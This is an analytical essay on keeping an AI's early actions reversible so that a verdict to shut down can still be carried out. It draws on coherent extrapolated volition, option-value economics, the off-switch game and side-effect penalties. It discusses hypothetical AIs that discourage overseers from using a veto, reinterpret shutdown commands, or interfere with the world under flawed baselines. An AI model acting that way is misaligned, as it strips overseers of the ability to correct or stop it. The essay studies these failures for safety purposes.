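# Keeping an AI's early actions reversible so that a verdict to stand down can be carried out

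## Extrapolated volition and the verdict to stand down

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful AI should do. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be, and would then act on the wishes that agree with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) set out the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay is about which goal to give the AI, which Yudkowsky thought was an easier problem than designing a framework for goals that would not wipe out humanity.

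An AI that carries out this inquiry might learn that humanity would want it to do very little, or to shut down. The inquiry's answer is the verdict, and an answer of this kind is a verdict to stand down. The AI may have been acting in the world for some time before it reaches the verdict. If people by then depend on it for food, or if it has released machines that nobody can recall, switching itself off may not give humanity what it wanted. A verdict is executable if, when the AI reaches it, someone can still carry it out without excessive harm or difficulty. The threat comes from irreversible actions, which make some previously possible state of the world impossible to reach, or reachable only with excessive harm or difficulty.

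### What the AI extrapolates

Yudkowsky introduced volition with an example about two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Although his decision is box A, his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who hands him box A follows his instruction without helping him.

Here the step from decision to volition is tiny. It becomes very large if Fred comes from a people who have never heard of AI and has to say what an AI's code should look like. He would need years of education, and he might drop most of his original beliefs in the process. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how unreliable such an extrapolation is, which he admitted were ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nothing the AI can compute will narrow it down. Muddle is self-contradiction,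 as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At short distance he agrees as soon as he hears it. At medium distance he needs long education and argument first, and at long distance he cannot understand his own extrapolated wish.

The extrapolation models people who know more, like the Fred who knows where the diamond is. They also think faster, so they reach the conclusions they would have reached after another week on the problem. They are closer to the people they wish to be, so if Fred wants to kill Steve out of a hatred that Fred himself condemns and hopes to outgrow, the killing is not part of his volition. They have also "grown up farther together", so the AI has to model people who argue with and influence one another.

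The word "coherent" limits what the AI may act on. Yudkowsky meant that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, unlike in a majority vote. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as saying that where extrapolated wishes settle into several different patterns, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself" (to satisfice is to settle for a good enough outcome). Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a simpler example. If people agree that they don't want a runaway AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the destruction and not interfere with the toppings.

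It is an open question how much people's extrapolated wishes would agree. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

### A first procedure that may replace itself

The AI needs a procedure for estimating people's volition from facts about them. Yudkowsky called the first such procedure the initial dynamic, and its purpose is to obtain a better one from humanity. He hoped to make it good enough to handle the request "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run", and he accepted that the resulting code might not extrapolate volition or even be an AI. Humanity might prefer a constitution or a legislative procedure. He liked this approach because it left room for programmers' mistakes. If they wrote their own moral principles into the AI, everyone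 would have to live with their errors permanently, whereas an initial dynamic only has to work well enough to find its own faults.

Self-replacement follows from the way Yudkowsky defined the AI. In *Re: Collective Volition*, a mailing-list message from June 2004, he explained that the AI would treat its own decisions, including those about its code, as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide. If humankind would decide to have no such AI, a correctly built one would reach the same decision about itself. The AI would not have the fixed goal of satisfying human wishes, since an AI with that goal might alter people until their wishes were easy to satisfy. His 2008 blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* described the aim as to find what has the most coherent support across the species and then "output new code that overwrites the current AI".

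### Verdicts that amount to standing down

Yudkowsky considered the case in which people, on reflection, want no AI to act on their extrapolated volitions. The system would then replace itself with something else that they want, or it "vanishes in a puff of smoke", by which he meant an orderly shutdown. He called this an escape hatch and argued that it needs no extra rule, because an AI that does what people would want will also remove itself if they would want it gone.

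Orderly shutdown is the clearest verdict to stand down. Replacement counts only if the successor does little, so a constitution that humans administer would qualify but a second superintelligence with a larger programme would not. The mildest version keeps the AI in place only for emergency help. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want roughly this, with the AI there to "apply emergency first aid to human civilization" while people did their own work and decided their own futures. He imagined that this would give humanity time to grow up, and that direct votes would replace extrapolation as people became wise enough for them.

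His personal picture of a good outcome went further. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, the superintelligence sets up a world that works by better rules, fades into the background, and ends by "folding up and vanishing when it is no longer needed". He added that his principles barred him from programming this in, because the AI had to ask humanity and not him. So the man who proposed CEV took a verdict to stand down seriously, and the possibility does not depend on a hostile reading of his proposal. His guess is weak evidence of what billions of people would want on reflection.

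The AI may also have to stop because no verdict comes. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave a problem pending rather than guess when spread and muddle grow too large, and to call a programmer, suspend, or shut down in a controlled way. He also accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, or that people might not want a machine to predict them at all. If the extrapolation fails, people have to manage without the AI, much as they would after a verdict of shutdown.

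### Why the AI may act before it knows

The AI's first action in the world, the verdict, and the execution of the verdict can happen at different times. The interim period is the time from the first action to the verdict. In the simplest design, the AI finishes extrapolating before it acts, so this period has no length. Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, read the proposal as such a plan to compute a final answer in advance, and preferred a superintelligence that continued to interact with people. There are reasons to doubt that the simplest design is possible.

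Extrapolation takes information and computing power. Yudkowsky had in mind a model of each person's mind, as detailed as the question requires, and a model of how those minds would influence each other. The AI would have to gather data on billions of people, which may itself be a large action in the world. He also thought an approximate extrapolation might establish, with 99% confidence, that a perfect one would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition, and that this might be enough for writing a successor. The AI could therefore have approximate answers to urgent questions well before it has precise answers to hard ones, and whether it should be there at all looks like a hard question.

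The extrapolation may also run in rounds. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005), Ben Goertzel imagined humanity studying the output of a first extrapolator, then a second one extrapolating the wishes of the people who had studied it, and so on until successive results agreed for a few rounds. He offered the scheme partly for amusement, but it shows how an interim period could last as long as humanity needs to study and debate several reports. Even in a single round, some answers depend on choices that people have not yet made, and no amount of computation can make those choices happen sooner.

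An AI that waits to act until its inquiry is complete may be too late to help anyone in an emergency. When Yudkowsky wrote, he believed that careless developers were on course to destroy humanity with an AI of their own, at a date nobody knew.

Hibbard complained that the proposal relies on a mature superintelligence to discover humanity's values and does not specify the values that drive its growth to maturity. He was thinking of how the AI learns, but the proposal also leaves open what should guide the AI's actions before the verdict. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV requires a solution to the whole extrapolation problem, and proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that not even extrapolated wishes may override. This floor could fill part of the gap from the first day, since it doesn't depend on a verdict. It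 does little for reversibility, though, because an honest, competent and lawful AI could still build things that nobody can take down.

### What the 2004 essay has on keeping options open

Several remarks in the essay apply to the interim period. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". An initial dynamic should not start out having already taken "one-way steps". It should take less consensus to rule out a narrow slice of the future than to steer people into one, and a warning may come from more distant future selves than an instruction may. Yudkowsky gave the example of an 80% chance that our unimaginably changed future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for no reason we can follow. That chance is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes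 that exist.

The cheesecake rule comes close to a policy for the interim period, since it protects what a later judgment might value and avoids remaking the world. Yet in the same essay Yudkowsky withdrew it, along with his other rules about coherence and influence, from the required parts of the initial dynamic. He worried that rules requiring broad agreement would make the programmers' first draft too hard to replace. A requirement to compromise, for instance, is almost impossible to abolish if abolishing it takes a compromise. He now regarded the rules as features of a world that humanity might choose to live in, and would include them in the initial dynamic only if they did not get in the way of rewriting it. His objection to one-way steps thus led him to stop requiring the preference for "no".

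This also makes clear that by a one-way step he meant one in the rules inside the procedure. He preferred a collective procedure to an individual one on similar grounds, since only the collective kind can turn into the other. The essay doesn't list forbidden early actions, and he did not supply the further argument needed to get from his principle to a rule about factories, power grids or copies of the AI. He also did not solve what he called the order-of-evaluation problem, which is how to stop the AI's own influence on the future from sending the extrapolation into a loop.

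Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers may shut down a running CEV, but they may not adjust it towards results they like, because that would amount to taking over the world. They could also leave the decision to a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who looks at the extrapolated outcome and decides only whether the AI should go ahead or stop. He was unsure whether the finished theory would call for a Last Judge, and Goertzel doubted that a yes or no could settle such subtle matters.

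Yudkowsky thought that at some point someone makes a last decision, after which the AI can no longer be switched off. Until then, he argued, the programmers can still stop it, and doing so leaves humanity "no worse off" than it was without the AI. That is plausible if the AI has only been computing, but if it has already acted, whether the claim is true depends on what it did.

### How the later account changed the proposal

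The Arbital article keeps the core of CEV but postpones it, because an open-ended mission with a recursive, value-laden goal is too hard to get right at the first attempt. It proposes that the first powerful AI be a "Task AGI", a general AI with a limited job, which would be to carry out some relatively simple "pivotal act" that gets humanity out of immediate danger. People would agree in advance to try CEV next. With the emergency over, the extrapolation can be done without hurry. But the first AI will already have made a decisive intervention, and any options it closed off will still be closed if the second AI returns a verdict to stand down.

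The article also has more elaborate checks. One person could inspect the output and answer 1 or 0, with no other information reaching the programmers after a 0; the suggested precaution is a room with explosives that go off on that answer. Another scheme has three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition, and then the volition of the project's contributors alone, which may only approve or reject the first result.
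2. After a rejection, it tries a "Fallback CEV", which leaves out those parts of people's extrapolated selves that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated volition approves or rejects this as well.
3. After a second rejection, the AI shuts down safely and people rethink.

All of these checks happen before the AI runs the result, so they can keep a bad verdict from taking effect, but they do nothing about actions the AI took during the checks.

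The Arbital article is less accepting of incoherence than the essay. According to the article, if extrapolated wishes don't agree on anything, the likely cause is a silly definition of wanting. In a 2023 note in the article, signed with his initials, Yudkowsky judges that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for humans at their present intelligence to try implementing, even with long deliberation. The article doesn't list forbidden early actions either.

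### When a verdict is executable

Suppose an AI spends its interim period ending an epidemic. It builds vaccine factories, delegates the deliveries to many smaller software agents, and takes over the health services' records. It then receives the verdict that it should shut down.

That verdict can be carried out only if stopping the AI also stops everything it set going. If the central program ends but the delivery agents keep running and restart one another, something humanity did not want is still acting in humanity's name. Stopping must also do no grave harm, and people would die if the factories halted in the middle of an epidemic. An AI that used only abortable plans, which it can break off at any point with little lasting effect, would be better able to carry out the verdict.

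A recent paper on groups of AI agents, *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), has a formal counterpart to these two conditions. Let *h* be the history of the group together with its present state, including what the agents remember and what work they have delegated. A supervisor has a set of authorised interventions *J*. Each has a risk, the worst-case probability that a prohibited effect still occurs within a fixed time, and a service level, the useful work that continues. With a ceiling *ε* on risk and a floor *u* under service, the acceptable interventions are

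$$\mathcal{F}_h = \{ J \in \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{auth}}(h) : \mathrm{Risk}_h(J) \le \epsilon,\ \mathrm{Service}_h(J) \ge u \}.$$

The group is reversible as long as this set has at least one member. In the paper's logistics example, the risk is that a dispatch still enters a region after the region has closed, and the service is delivery to the other regions. Because the set depends on *h*, the agents' own actions can empty it even if the off switch still works.

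The parallel stops at full shutdown. In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, the group still supplies the service after the intervention, but a retired AI supplies none. The remaining condition is therefore that people can carry on without it. Someone has to know how to run the vaccine factories and read the records. People also have to cope with whoever builds the next AI. Hibbard asked what would prevent others from creating superintelligence by different means once this one had failed to find a reliable volition and declined to go on. The condition cannot require safety from every rival, since people did not have that before the AI existed. A fair reading is that they should be at least as able to run and defend their affairs as they were before its first action, and able to try again with a better procedure if they still want an AI.

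## What waiting for the verdict is worth

An AI that expects a verdict on its own role has a reason to put off whatever the verdict might forbid. In the 1970s, economists worked out how strong this reason is for decisions about land. A dam permanently floods a valley before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, showed that a planner who expects to learn more should, under some assumptions about costs and benefits, make fewer irreversible changes now than one who doesn't. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. For an AI in its interim period, the verdict is what it expects to learn, and the irreversible changes are any projects that would block a stand-down.

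### Quasi-option value

Quasi-option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until expected information arrives. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the original argument with two periods. In the first period, a planner either develops a tract of land (*d* = 1) or leaves it alone (*d* = 0), and development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns *θ*, everything that was uncertain about future benefits. If the land is still untouched, the planner can then develop it or leave it alone.

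Let *B*₁(*d*) be the benefit in the first period and *B*₂(*d*, *θ*) the benefit in the second. A planner who waits, learns *θ* and then picks the better option can expect

$$\hat{V}(0) = B_1(0) + E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}\big].$$

A planner who waits but learns nothing has to choose on averages, and can expect

$$V^*(0) = B_1(0) + \max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\}.$$

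Quasi-option value is the difference between them:

$$\hat{V}(0) - V^*(0) = E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\} \ge 0.$$

The value of being able to act on the verdict is never negative, because someone who can pick the better option in each case does at least as well on average as someone who must pick one option for all cases. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk. A planner who has already developed a piece of land gains nothing from later news about whether to develop it, because there is nothing left to choose.

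Suppose an AI can build a large project either immediately or after the verdict, and it assigns a probability of 0.1 to a verdict to stand down. The project is worth 100 if the verdict is to continue and −200 if it blocks a stand-down. Building early adds 5 whatever the verdict, and not building is worth 0.

| Choice | Calculation at probability 0.1 | Value at 0.1 | Value at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
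| Build now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 + 5 | 75 | 99 |
| Wait for the verdict, then decide | 0.9 × 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Build later without learning the verdict | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 | 70 | 94 |

At a probability of 0.1, the AI should wait. The information is worth 90 − 70 = 20, which is the avoided loss of 200 multiplied by the 0.1 probability of suffering it. Building now would be better only if the early benefit were more than 20. At a probability of 0.02, the information is worth 4, which is less than the early benefit of 5, so building now is better by 1. The two choices are equally good at a probability of 0.025.

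The project's value of 100 doesn't affect this comparison, because an AI that waits still gets the 100 if the verdict is to continue. A project's high value is therefore not a reason to start it early. Waiting is better when the delay itself loses less than the probability of a stand-down verdict multiplied by the harm of blocking it.

An AI that ignored the coming verdict would make the wrong choice at 0.1. It would compare building now, worth 75, with building later, worth 70, and start at once. Fisher admitted that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, had made the same mistake by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages and leaving out the chance to learn.

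The value of the information also differs slightly from the advantage of waiting. Fisher argued that quasi-option value equals the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had defined for business investment, where a firm can postpone paying for a factory until it knows the price of its product. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) separates the two. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if one has held back, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of holding back when one expects to learn. In the example, the quasi-option value is 20, which the AI gains from the information if it waits, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 15, because the AI gives up the early benefit of 5 by waiting.

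### When waiting is worth less

The verdict may be unreliable. If an interim estimate of humanity's wishes never raised a false alarm but detected only half of the cases in which people want the AI gone, waiting for it would be worth 80 instead of 90. Waiting would still be better than building now as long as the estimate detected more than a quarter of those cases.

The verdict may also be slow. If the early benefit of 5 comes every year, a four-year delay cancels the whole value of the information. An extrapolation that runs in several rounds could easily take that long.

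The calculation changes again if the AI can dismantle the project. Suppose that dismantling it after a verdict to stand down loses 30 in value, and that the verdict can then still be carried out. Building now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 30 + 5 = 92, slightly more than waiting. An AI can therefore sometimes get the benefit of acting early by choosing a design it can undo, but it has to be right about the loss from undoing it. If the dismantling might fail, the AI should include the chance of failure times 200 in that loss.

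The prospect of a verdict can even be a reason to build sooner. With a probability of 0.5 and a dismantling cost of 8, an AI that will never learn the verdict should never build, since the project would lose 45 on average if built now and 50 if built later. If the AI will learn the verdict in time to take the project down, building now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 8 + 5 = 51, against 50 for waiting.

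Larry Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found the general condition behind such reversals. Let *x* be how far the AI goes before the news, *π* its beliefs after hearing it, and *J*(*x*, *π*) the best value it can then expect. Under some technical conditions, better information lowers the best *x* if ∂*J*/∂*x* is concave in *π* and raises it if ∂*J*/∂*x* is convex. When a project is all or nothing and permanent, the condition for waiting always holds. Building leaves no later choice, so its expected value is linear in the AI's beliefs. Waiting lets the AI choose the better of two such linear values, and the maximum of two linear functions is convex. The value of building minus the value of waiting is therefore concave. If the AI can undo the project at some loss of value, building also leaves a later choice, and better information can favor either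 building or waiting.

Most real projects can also be built at different scales. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a planner can choose any level of development from none to full. An AI could start with one factory or by supplying one city, and the loss from a stand-down might rise sharply only at some later point, which the two-period example doesn't locate.

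Acting and waiting may also both have irreversible effects. OECD guidance on cost–benefit analysis notes that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the benefits it protects, and gives the example of investment in fishing fleets, which owners cannot readily convert to other uses. Charles Kolstad (1996) and Robert Pindyck (2000) studied this problem in pollution policy. Pollution that stays in the environment is a reason to cut emissions early, but money spent on cleaning equipment cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait until one knows that the equipment is needed. The better choice depends on which effect is larger.

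### What holding back costs

In the example, waiting loses a benefit of at most 5. If the project is a cure for a common disease, that loss is the lives of people the cure would have saved, and a later verdict to continue will not bring them back.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year and 310 million over a five-year interim period. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then raises average life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be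 about 33%.

He then lets the risk fall with time as safety research advances. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right),$$

or zero where the formula gives a negative number. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years when the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months when it starts at 20%. Very slow progress can shorten the wait as well as very fast progress, since people gain little by waiting for research that hardly lowers the risk.

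Another of Bostrom's models is closer to the problem of the verdict. The planner doesn't know the risk, and tests return a pass or a fail as safety work goes on. No fixed launch date is best. The best plan is to launch early if the tests keep passing and hold off if they fail. Bostrom says this is useful only if the people in charge let the results affect what they do. Similarly, an interim AI gains nothing from learning the verdict if its earlier actions have left it only one way to respond.

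These models measure outcomes by the length and quality of existing people's lives, and they define catastrophe as everyone dying. If people lived for 1,400 years under an AI that they would, on reflection, have wanted to retire, the models would count this as a success unless the quality weight happened to reflect the loss. So the figures show how much harm a delay can do, but they don't show that avoiding a delay is worth blocking a stand-down. Bostrom restricted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to existing people, and in a forum post introducing it he cautioned that a full judgment would need other important factors. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, takes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

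Counting future people as well makes the loss from delay far larger but the case for haste weaker. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion possible human lives, even if all of them are biological. He still concluded that a utilitarian should put reducing risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delays people can influence last for years or decades. On that view, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk that humanity never gets there is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has to give speed more weight, because those people may die before the benefits arrive.

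In the long term, the value of waiting depends mainly on whether it makes a permanent disaster more or less likely. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An AI that can no longer step aside when people would want it gone might cause such a loss, but so might a hostile AI that somebody else launches while the first one is waiting.

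Yudkowsky expected rivals because cheaper computing reduces the skill a careless developer needs to build something lethal. He thought it did nothing to make a safe AI easier to build, so the danger from a rival would grow with each year of waiting. Bostrom's later paper lists ways a pause can backfire. For example, work can move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, parties to an agreement can cheat, and improvements in hardware and algorithms can accumulate and make the eventual advance more abrupt. He finds it less troubling when a front-runner gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he judges that today's developers lead by only a few months, which would leave little time to extrapolate humanity's wishes.

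Suppose we add a rival to the example. If we wait, there is a chance *q* that someone launches a destructive AI, which would mean a loss of 200 and the end of the project. Suppose also that building now would have prevented the launch. Waiting is then worth 90 − 290*q*, which drops below 75 once *q* exceeds about 5%, so a small chance of a rival can outweigh a 10% chance of a stand-down. This applies only to projects that could stop the rival. A network of vaccine factories would not stop a hostile AI, so the danger from rivals is no reason to build one early.

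The projects that would stop a rival may also be among the hardest to undo. Bostrom warns that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the future in a totalitarian direction, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. An AI that policed the world's computers to keep rivals away would be running such an apparatus, and might be very hard to retire. The rules that govern the AI before the verdict should determine how much it may do in such an emergency.

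The figure of 170,000 deaths a day is a very loose upper limit on the deaths that a reversibility rule would allow. The AI could not prevent all of them, and preventing many of the rest would not require an irreversible action. It could suggest a drug, publish the evidence, and leave the trials and manufacture to people who would carry on without it. The only deaths attributable to the rule are those that no abortable plan could prevent. Nobody has estimated that number, and it may not be small, because saving lives quickly and at scale may require the kind of system that people come to depend on.

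An interim AI could spend its first years on treatments that doctors could continue without it. This would save lives and also allow more time for the verdict. In Bostrom's models, a large fall in ordinary death rates before launch lengthens the best delay, because fewer people die in the meantime. The effect is modest when he discounts future years at 3% and larger at 1.5%.

### Whether an uncertain AI would hold back by itself

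An AI that maximises expected value, expects a verdict and has the right figures will do the calculation in the table without being told to, and will wait when waiting is better. Such an AI seems not to need a separate rule about irreversible actions, and a well-known result about off switches appears to support this view.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, *U*, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. The person knows *U*, and if perfectly rational, will allow the action when *U* is positive and press the switch when it is negative. The robot's gain from leaving the decision to the person is

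$$\Delta = E[\max\{U, 0\}] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\}.$$

This is the formula for quasi-option value, with the person's decision as the new information. This value is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be above or below zero. If *U* is 100 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1, acting is worth 70, deferring is worth 90, and the gain is again 20. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the person's use of it is evidence about what the person wants.

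The incentive to defer shrinks when the person makes mistakes. If the person wrongly stops a good action or wrongly allows a bad one in a fraction *ε* of cases, deferring is worth 90 − 110*ε* and is no longer the better choice once *ε* exceeds about 18%. The incentive also vanishes if the robot becomes certain of *U*, since a perfectly rational person's decision then gives it no new information and a fallible person's mistakes can only make the outcome worse. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) develops this contrast. An AI that is uncertain about its goal prefers to defer if its beliefs are well calibrated and its overseer is rational, but one that regards its goal as settled and expects an override to correct nothing has a reason to make overrides less likely, whatever the goal is.

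According to Clark, even an AI that correctly aims at human welfare has this reason. It would not destroy the people it serves, but it could still arrange matters so that they never use their veto. Clark acknowledges that it is disputed how many real systems have settled goals in this sense. An AI running an initial dynamic should start out uncertain, but it may grow confident long before the extrapolation is finished. As its estimate of the chance of a stand-down falls, its reason to wait weakens, even if the estimate is mistaken.

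Ryan Carey (2018) made the objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI learns what a person values from what the person does. Carey constructed cases in which programmers' mistakes in the AI's prior beliefs or its model of possible rewards remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The AI takes the command as evidence about what is valuable. If its model excludes the true explanation, that shutdown is best, it will interpret the command some other way and carry on.

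In the two-period example, suppose the true probability of a stand-down is 0.1 but the AI puts it at 0.001. The AI then values the information at only 0.2, less than the early benefit of 5, so it builds at once. It expects to gain about 105, but the true expected value is 75, and waiting would have been worth 90. Underestimating the harm has the same effect. If the AI has the correct probability but puts the harm of a blocked stand-down at 20 instead of 200, it values the information at 2 and still builds at once. If it gives a stand-down a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise that probability, and the AI would take even a finished verdict to stand down as a fault in the extrapolation.

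Carey constructed his cases, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often they would. They are directly relevant to an initial dynamic, because its programmers would write it before they knew what humanity wanted. Carey proposed looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module works, rather than that an entire prior and reward function are correct.

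The off-switch game also leaves out how an AI's actions in the interim period can make a later shutdown worse, because it fixes the value of switching the robot off at 0 whatever the robot has done earlier. An AI that has been running hospitals for five years may be willing to be switched off, but people may depend on it too much to switch it off. To protect the value of a later shutdown, the AI has to limit what it does long before anyone tries to shut it down.

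### When a separate rule adds something

If an AI has the right probabilities, the right values and a correct idea of what it will learn, a rule against irreversible actions can only make it do worse. At a probability of 0.02, the rule would stop it from building now and leave it worse off by 1. The rule protects against an AI that is wrong about these things and can't tell.

Suppose the AI puts the chance of a verdict to stand down at 0.02, but its designers think the true figure may be 0.1. Making the AI wait for the verdict loses 1 unit of value if the AI is right and gains 15 if it is wrong. The rule is therefore worth having if the designers think there is more than a one in sixteen chance that the AI is wrong. Designers making a first attempt to extrapolate humanity's wishes could easily have that much doubt.

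But if building early were worth 30 instead of 5, the rule would lose 26 when the AI is right and 10 when it is wrong, so no amount of doubt about the AI's estimate within that range would justify the rule. An absolute ban on irreversible action is therefore hard to defend. A better rule would make the AI hold back by default but allow exceptions when delay does great and demonstrable harm, provided the AI's own confidence is not the only evidence for them.

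The rule guards against the AI being wrong about the verdict, so it also has to depend on something that people can check without relying on the AI's beliefs, such as how many outcomes an action closes off. If it forbade only actions that the AI expects to block a likely stand-down, it would forbid nothing for an AI that thought a stand-down almost impossible.

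## Measuring how many outcomes an action closes off

Research on measuring how many outcomes an action closes off grew out of the smaller problem of keeping robots from doing unnecessary damage. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way because nobody told it that the vase mattered. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so a general penalty for such damage would help. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) split such penalties into parts and tested the parts in small simulated worlds. An AI waiting for a verdict on whether to stand down needs a similar measure, but the flaws found in those simulations would be far more serious in its case.

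### The parts of a penalty

The agents in this research learn from numerical rewards. At step *t* the world is in state *s*ₜ, the agent takes action *a*ₜ, and it receives a reward *r* for progress on its task. The designers subtract a penalty:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

The baseline *s*′ is the state of the world that the designers compare the actual state to. The function *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and *β* sets how much weight that deviation gets relative to the task.

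A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions, which would stop an agent from making an omelette because it couldn't break the eggs. With a suitable *β*, the penalty outweighs the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

The simplest measures of deviation use reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*:

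$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\,\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}.$$

Here *π* is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the state under that policy. The discount factor *γ*ᵣ is at most 1. If *γ*ᵣ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. If *γ*ᵣ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and *R* is the highest probability of ever reaching the state.

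Unreachability is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

This measure takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues call this flaw magnitude insensitivity. An interim AI would incur the maximum penalty with its first small irreversible act, perhaps a public statement that it cannot take back. If the baseline stayed fixed, the penalty would then give the AI no further reason to avoid damaging the power grid.

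Relative reachability corrects this by looking at every state and not only at the baseline. It is the average loss of reachability over the set *S* of all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so it incurs a larger penalty. Because of the maximum in the formula, only losses count, so an action incurs no penalty for making new states reachable.

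Attainable utility replaces states with goals. The designers choose a set 𝓡 of reward functions, which can be random, and calculate the best score *V*ᵣ that the agent could achieve on each:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

Alexander Turner and colleagues built a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP) on this idea. In its usual form, AUP penalises an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

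### What to compare the world with

The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. It works well if only the agent causes change. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a diner. The agent has to reach a goal square, and can do so just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline may have a reason to interfere by taking the dish off the belt.

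For an interim AI, all of humanity is in the diner's position. People grow up, have children, change their minds and die, and nobody can undo any of it. An AI that compares every day with its first day has a reason to freeze human life to prevent such changes. A higher *β*, which more cautious designers would choose, strengthens that reason. The AI might also obstruct the debate through which humanity was supposed to reach a verdict, because people can't unlearn what the debate teaches them.

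The second baseline is inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. Doing nothing may still lead to terrible results that the agent didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses such a baseline as a reference point for measuring impact rather than as a standard of good performance.

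Using inaction as the comparison can lead an agent to undo its own work when its task is to prevent something. In a second test, a vase travels along the belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the rescued vase remains a deviation. The agent can collect its reward and then remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

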